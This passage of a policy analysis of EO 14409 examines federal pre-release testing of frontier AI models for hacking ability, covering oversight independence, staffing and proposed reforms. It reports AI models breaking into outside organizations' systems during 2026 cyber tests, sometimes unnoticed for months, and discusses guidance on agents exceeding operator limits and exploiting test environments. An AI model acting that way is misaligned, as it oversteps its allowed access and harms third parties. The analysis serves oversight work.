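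Lawmakers need the information too. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature was considering AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and State Senator Josh Becker supported the lawsuit with a declaration. More immediately, Congress had to consider renewing the legal protections for companies that share information. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse depends on these protections, but the administration had not published the clearinghouse's terms. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the protections, which lapsed for about six weeks in fall 2025 and were due to expire again on September 30, 2026.

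The test results would probably help buyers more than the framework would. A hospital choosing an AI agent to read its email could use a federal comparison of how easily attackers can hijack the leading American models. CAISI has published such figures only in its reports on Chinese models. It gives the most detail about models that anyone can download and test, and the least about unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

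### Middle courses

Both Protect Democracy and the coalition accept that some information should stay secret, so the question is how much the government can safely release.

ABC News compares AI testing with car crash tests, whose results the government shares with the public. The comparison works better for results than for test questions, because training a model on leaked answers only makes its score less reliable, while redesigning a car to pass a known crash test usually makes it safer in that kind of crash.

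NIST publishes AITE's procedure but not its tasks. It announced the program openly but keeps the test data "exclusive", as Kelley puts it in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

A closer precedent is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the NSA and other agencies decide whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the rules in 2017, including which agencies take part and what they must consider, but individual decisions can stay classified. If the government can publish rules for something that sensitive, it can probably publish rules for reviewing AI models. A public version of the framework could leave out the test questions and still explain whom to contact, when the 30 days begin, when an update counts as a new model, and how to become a trusted partner.

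The government could publish the main results of a model's security tests some weeks after the model's release and leave out anything that defenders had not yet fixed. Security researchers similarly often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, normally waits 45 days.

Other federal programs commonly publish summaries. The Pentagon's weapons testing office publishes an unclassified annual report and can put secret results in classified reports. FedRAMP lists the cloud services it has authorized but restricts access to the detailed security assessments. A yearly summary for EO 14409 could give the number of models submitted and designated, the average length of a review, and the number of partners in each industry. With only four or five models a year, readers might guess which figures belong to which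 company, but such totals seem unlikely to endanger national security.

A panel of outside experts with security clearances could check whether the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability well and whether officials choose trusted partners fairly. JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, has reviewed secret nuclear weapons work for decades. In 2006 it examined the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long warheads' plutonium cores last, and the government released an unclassified summary.

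The public would still have to trust the panel's conclusions, and many of the people best qualified to serve on it work for the companies whose models the government tests. Such a panel can also lose its independence or stop working. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews secret intelligence programs and publishes what it can. Congress established it, but in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving it too few to do its normal work.

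## How well does the framework serve as security policy?

The framework gives defenders some warning of what the next closed American model can do, and most analysts who reviewed EO 14409 thought that was worth having. It does much less about accidents before release, models whose developers don't take part, and dangers other than hacking. Closing those gaps would mostly take money or an act of Congress.

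*Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations commentaries by Matthew Ferren and Nguyen, suggests a useful standard. Ferren describes the policy as an attempt to create a period when defenders have the strongest hacking models and attackers don't. By that standard, a review succeeds only if someone uses that period to patch flaws. Ferren expects this to be difficult because finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and a school district or water utility may struggle to install even ordinary patches.

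### Scope: is hacking the right trigger?

Soon after Trump signed the order, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued that designation should also depend on a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and on how well it can do AI research by itself (*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien). Otherwise the government might not see those risks coming. A model that speeds up AI research could make every later model arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for each one.

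The reply is that hacking is the danger attackers can exploit today. Nitansha Bansal made this case in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), an Atlantic Council collection of ten experts' reactions. Hacking is also easier to test than most other dangers.

Vinh Nguyen, the other Council on Foreign Relations commentator, would widen the definition in a different way, to include the software and networks around a model. But Nguyen warned that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people able to do the testing.

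Starting with hacking was therefore reasonable. Leaving the other dangers without a publicly assigned agency is harder to justify, now that Trump has rescinded Biden's memorandum. A biological threshold would not require a new agency, because CAISI and the Energy Department already have some of the expertise.

### Timing: the summer 2026 incidents

The framework puts the review before release, on the assumption that most of the danger starts when outsiders get the model. Three developers disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 that don't fit this assumption.

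| Disclosed | Developer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **July 21** | OpenAI | Models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| **July 30** | Anthropic | Models gained access to three organizations' systems, in the earliest cases in April |
| **August 5** | Meta | A model hacked another company |

All of this happened while the developers or their partners were testing the models. OpenAI's models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both running with reduced safeguards for the test, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta's model was also in a cybersecurity test. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) described it as the third such case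 in recent weeks.

The developers were slow to notice. Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). At least one incident had therefore gone unrecognized for about three months.

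A 30-day review before release would probably not have prevented these incidents. The review measures how well a model can hack, and the developers were already measuring that when the incidents occurred. Government testers face the same risk because they also give capable models hacking tasks with reduced safeguards.

A review could also easily miss this kind of behavior. Anthropic found its three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. If a federal tester did 500 runs and the rate were the same, the chance of seeing at least one incident would be

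1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^500 ≈ 1%

The true rate could be much higher in a test with internet access. Anthropic's incidents happened because some test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and most of the 141,000 runs may have had no such connection. But the calculation still shows why a short review is a poor way to find rare accidents.

Joe O'Brien of IAPS proposed that the NSA also consider models that developers never intend to release. Companies often use their best models internally long before the public gets them, and may keep some for their own research. He and Rosen published the proposal seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, which makes it look prescient. The policy would be much more intrusive, though. A model in training changes constantly, so the government would need either continuous access or an agreed point at which testing starts.

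### The guidance on incidents

The government's main public response was NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 16, 2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become an incident. Hijacking by a planted instruction doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident, because someone did instruct the agent. This distinction is useful because hijacked agents and agents that stray by themselves need different remedies. For example, resistance to planted instructions would not have helped Hugging Face.

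Much of the advice is ordinary good security practice. Developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and be able to stop them quickly. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test environment. Restricting connections to an approved list might well have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and better monitoring could have revealed them in April.

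The last three practices are to coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The NSA (2026) strongly encouraged organizations to adopt the guidance, but the guidance has no penalties and is hard to reconcile with the Super Intelligence Force's statement that reporting is "not optional". The agencies also left incident severity scores for future work. Without an agreed scale, one company may report every blocked connection while another reports only confirmed break-ins.

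The government had been working on AI incidents before the disclosures. On May 14, NIST held a workshop on them with more than 400 participants, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The findings, published on November 2, list future work that includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying who is responsible for what.

Legal liability could give developers a stronger reason to be careful, but that liability is uncertain. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes growing attention to whether the main federal hacking law covers AI agents that enter systems without authorization. The Supreme Court has read that law narrowly.

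### Independence: who checks the NSA?

The Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors.

Such errors could be ordinary. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50%, but a fault in the grading program marks every answer to ten tasks wrong. A model that can solve 54% of such tasks would score about 49% and avoid designation. A second team with access to the logs would probably find the fault within days. The NSA might find it too, but people often miss flaws in tests they built.

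Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as writing, "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." His claim about the label is most plausible for models already on sale, which the NSA could test as a customer. A developer that keeps its model private can withhold the access that most tests need.

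Steven Tiell, one of the Atlantic Council experts, was more concerned that hospitals, utilities and state governments would have to act on assessments that they "cannot independently verify". Jen Roberts, in the same collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, expected that measuring models' offensive limits before release would give the government a significant intelligence advantage and influence both its offensive and defensive doctrine. That would benefit national security, but it would add to the NSA's conflict of interest.

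The case for the present arrangement is that few organizations know as much about real attacks as the Director's, and dividing the job would slow it down. The Director must also consult other officials, but they work for the same president and may not have the staff to repeat a test, so consultation is a weak substitute for an independent check.

### Capacity: are 30 days and the present staff enough?

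Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council counted about two months between the announcement of Mythos and a coordinated federal response. He suggested that if agencies needed 60 days when the danger was already widely reported, 30 days may be too few.

Bearman noted that independent evaluators already have trouble reaching firm conclusions in the short time companies give them. Under the order, the government would also use the model for defense during the same 30 days. He wanted longer access and clear expectations about what a developer must do with the findings before it passes the model on. The order sets no such expectations, so even thorough testing could have no effect on the release.

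Staff losses make the problem worse. The Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed a further $700 million budget cut. It also described a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. Ferren suggested that the Treasury got such a prominent role partly because it was one of the few places with capacity left.

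The average workload looks manageable, but reviews won't be evenly spaced, so specialists will sometimes have to cover more of them at once. If six developers each submitted four models a year and every review took 30 days, there would be 24 reviews and 720 days of testing a year, or about two reviews under way at a time on average. If reviews started at random, four or more would be under way about 14% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because developers often release models in response to a competitor. CAISI's budget could pay for 33 specialists, which is about 16 per review when two are under way and about 8 when there are four.

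O'Brien recommended a reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances, for emergencies. This would help with peaks in the workload and cost less than a larger permanent staff, but many suitable people work for AI companies and couldn't easily review their own employer's model or a competitor's.

Organizations also lack the capacity to patch software flaws, and that shortage is probably more serious. Safa Shahwan Edwards of the Atlantic Council and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS pointed out that access to a strong model does little for an organization without the staff to use it. The national database of known software flaws already has a historically high backlog, according to Sara Ann Brackett, also of the Atlantic Council. She thought the Treasury's clearinghouse would add "another cook to an already crowded kitchen". A longer government review wouldn't fix any of this, and a small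 hospital would benefit more from having a technician for a week than from another month of testing.

### Reach: open-weight and foreign models

Criminals and foreign governments don't need the models that go through review if they can download something nearly as good. Ferren expected other models to have Mythos's abilities soon. Researchers had already used open-weight systems to reproduce some of Mythos's reasoning about software flaws.

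This limits the framework but doesn't make it pointless, because defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up. In the release described earlier, trusted partners get a model on March 31, 2027 and the public gets it on April 21. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, a comparable one will appear between late August and late November. The partners would have three weeks before the public release and roughly five to eight months before anyone could download a comparable model. The review can't delay the open-weight model, but it can help defenders start preparing earlier.

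The framework will have little effect on some attackers. Ferren wrote that ransomware gangs may still find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords than to build new attacks with AI, and that China's hackers already get into poorly defended infrastructure with little trouble. Roberts expected the order to do more against opportunistic criminals, who look for targets that are slow to patch, than against hostile states.

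Including American open-weight models in the framework would close part of the gap. The burden would fall partly on small developers and universities, and some users would probably switch to Chinese models that are not subject to American review.

Foreign developers are largely out of reach. CAISI can test their models, but it has no practical way to make a Chinese company wait.

Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS instead proposed expanding the clearinghouse into an exchange where AI and cloud companies pool signs of malicious agents. The exchange would look for attacks from any model, so it could help stop attacks that use models no federal agency has reviewed. Companies would have to share sensitive data about their networks, which they may not want to do without legal protection.

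### The fear of losing ground to China

David Sacks reportedly feared that federal review would help China, but he dropped his opposition after the review period fell from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council shares the concern about China but thinks the signed order strikes the right balance "at least for now". He much prefers it to broad licensing.

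The change mattered because a 90-day delay would be about three quarters of the four-month lead over GLM-5.2 in hacking, while a 30-day delay would be about a quarter.

Even these figures overstate the loss, because a review delays a model's release and not its development. While the government tests the model, the company can keep using it and training the next one. The company does lose some sales and customer feedback, so a long delay on every model could eventually slow research, but a single 30-day delay is unlikely to do so.

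China also reviews models before release. Matt Petit, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, described mandatory safety evaluations there, including checks of political alignment. Once a model passes, he said, the government quickly pushes it into industry. If Petit is right, a country can have much heavier review than the United States and still adopt AI fast, though Chinese developers might be even faster without the reviews.

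*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues, contrary to Sacks, that a policy that looks too weak could damage the AI industry's position. AI companies' high valuations depend on people using their products, and most Americans distrust AI and want more regulation. This argument is plausible, but distrust has not prevented rapid adoption so far.

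### Durability

A later president could revoke EO 14409 in a day. Petit argued that an executive order has no legislative weight, so new laws would be needed for local infrastructure operators to adopt the reviewed models widely.

Testing may outlast the order. CSIS described the order as largely an expansion of arrangements that CAISI already had with most major developers. The oldest of those arrangements outlasted Biden's executive order. Companies and officials both found the testing useful, which seems to have protected it better than the presidential documents did.

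The framework's survival has depended on individual decisions, any of which could have gone the other way. A developer can leave, and a Commerce secretary who dislikes the work can cut it back. Some risks may take several years of consistent measurement to understand.

### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon designate qualified federally funded research centers to assess frontier models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers, such as MITRE's security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are privately run organizations that do long-term research for the government. Many already have secure facilities and suitable contracts, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess.

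This would give the NSA a competent second opinion. But the centers get much of their funding from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the agency they were checking. A second assessment would also take time. If it took five days, it would use a sixth of the 30-day window. It might be more efficient for a center to examine the whole benchmark once or twice a year, and individual models only when the result is close.

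Under the same proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. For example, a partner might have to run an electricity network and have staff who can act on a reported flaw within two days. A utility that didn't qualify would know what to improve. More applicants might mean more places from which someone could steal a model, but the agencies could still cap the number of partners. Publishing criteria needs no new law and little money, so it is probably the best place to start.

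The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, separate from GOLD EAGLE, to accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Companies that opt in would fund it through fees.

The main benefit is that a developer couldn't choose a lenient auditor. The companies that promised in December to hire external auditors can apparently still pick their own. But a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out of an opt-in system. Finding enough qualified auditors would also take time, and many of them have worked for the same few companies.

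Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Developers would voluntarily submit their models to it up to 30 days before release. Taylor, who helped set up CAISI's predecessor, objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. FINRA is also more demanding than the proposal suggests, because most brokers must belong to it by law and a federal regulator oversees it.

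Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of tests alongside the classified ones and to place engineers with the teams that build frontier models. He compares today's evaluations to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it is too late to learn which step went wrong. Embedded engineers could have noticed the summer's problems earlier. But they would cost a lot, and engineers who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the company's views.

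Agencies could then require test evidence from vendors when buying AI. This might affect more developers than an executive order would, because nearly all developers want federal customers. Taylor's comparison with cryptography is less convincing. NIST can publish its cryptography standards without weakening them because a good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works. Publishing an AI test can make the test less reliable, because developers can train their models on it.

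**A statutory basis and more money for CAISI.** A law would protect the center from abolition and could require it to report to Congress, but it wouldn't stop the White House from directing the center's work. IFP, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the current maximum. IFP has also tried to estimate the cost of each group of tasks the administration has given CAISI, which is a more sensible way to set a budget than choosing a round number. The $20 million in the House bill would still leave CAISI much too small for the job critics want it to do.

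Mandatory testing is the only proposal that would reliably cover developers that don't want to take part. It could also apply before a company uses a model internally, and give the government clear authority to delay a release, so officials wouldn't need to improvise with export controls. In exchange, companies should get published rules, deadlines for the government and a right to appeal.

A legal requirement has larger drawbacks too. Any shortage of testers would delay products, and the delay would hurt small developers most. Passing a weak test could also give buyers false confidence. Congress would therefore do better to fund the testers before making their approval compulsory, or at least to do both in the same law.

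### Congress after the elections

The bills introduced in 2026 would address different weaknesses:

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **House CAISI bill** | Legal status, some of the funding shortage | Testing stays voluntary |
| **MONITOR Act** | Opting out, because release would need approval | How independent the private verifiers are |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The lack of a regulator that can block dangerous models | How independent the private verifiers are |
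| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Timing, because testing would come before internal use | Most measures wait 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the summer's incidents, but it would also need the most government staff, and agencies don't have them yet.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas. Committees could subpoena the August framework. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

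Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Money and a legal basis for CAISI probably have the best chance, since the House science committee's vote was unanimous. Mandatory approval is much less likely while Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, though another serious incident could quickly improve its chances.

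### Britain, California and the European Union

Other governments have made different choices about the same problems.

| | Who does the testing | Is it compulsory? | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EO 14409** | Federal agencies | No | Hacking |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | The government | No | Hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control |
| **California's SB 53** | The developer | Disclosure is compulsory, government testing isn't | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
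| **EU code of practice** | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

A voluntary system can cover more dangers and publish more results, as Britain's does. Its institute's much larger budget probably explains much of the difference. But the institute cannot stop an American company from releasing a model, so its approach does not address developers who refuse to take part.

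California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that under the law companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but EO 14409 has no such provision. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's.

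SB 53 might not have covered the summer's incidents, though. Under the law, a loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. Some deception of the developer also counts, but a break-in that hurts nobody might not. A federal incident law would need a lower threshold and should probably cover near-misses too.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most demanding of the three. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess several kinds of severe risk, report to the EU's AI Office and tell it about serious incidents. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must still meet their duties under the EU's AI Act some other way, and the Commission can fine them if they don't. Under EO 14409, by contrast, companies can choose not to take part at all. The code does add paperwork, and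 EU officials still depend heavily on what developers tell them and know far less about hacking than the NSA does.

Many other countries also have weak incident reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. If an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a company in a country without such arrangements, the company may have nowhere to report it.
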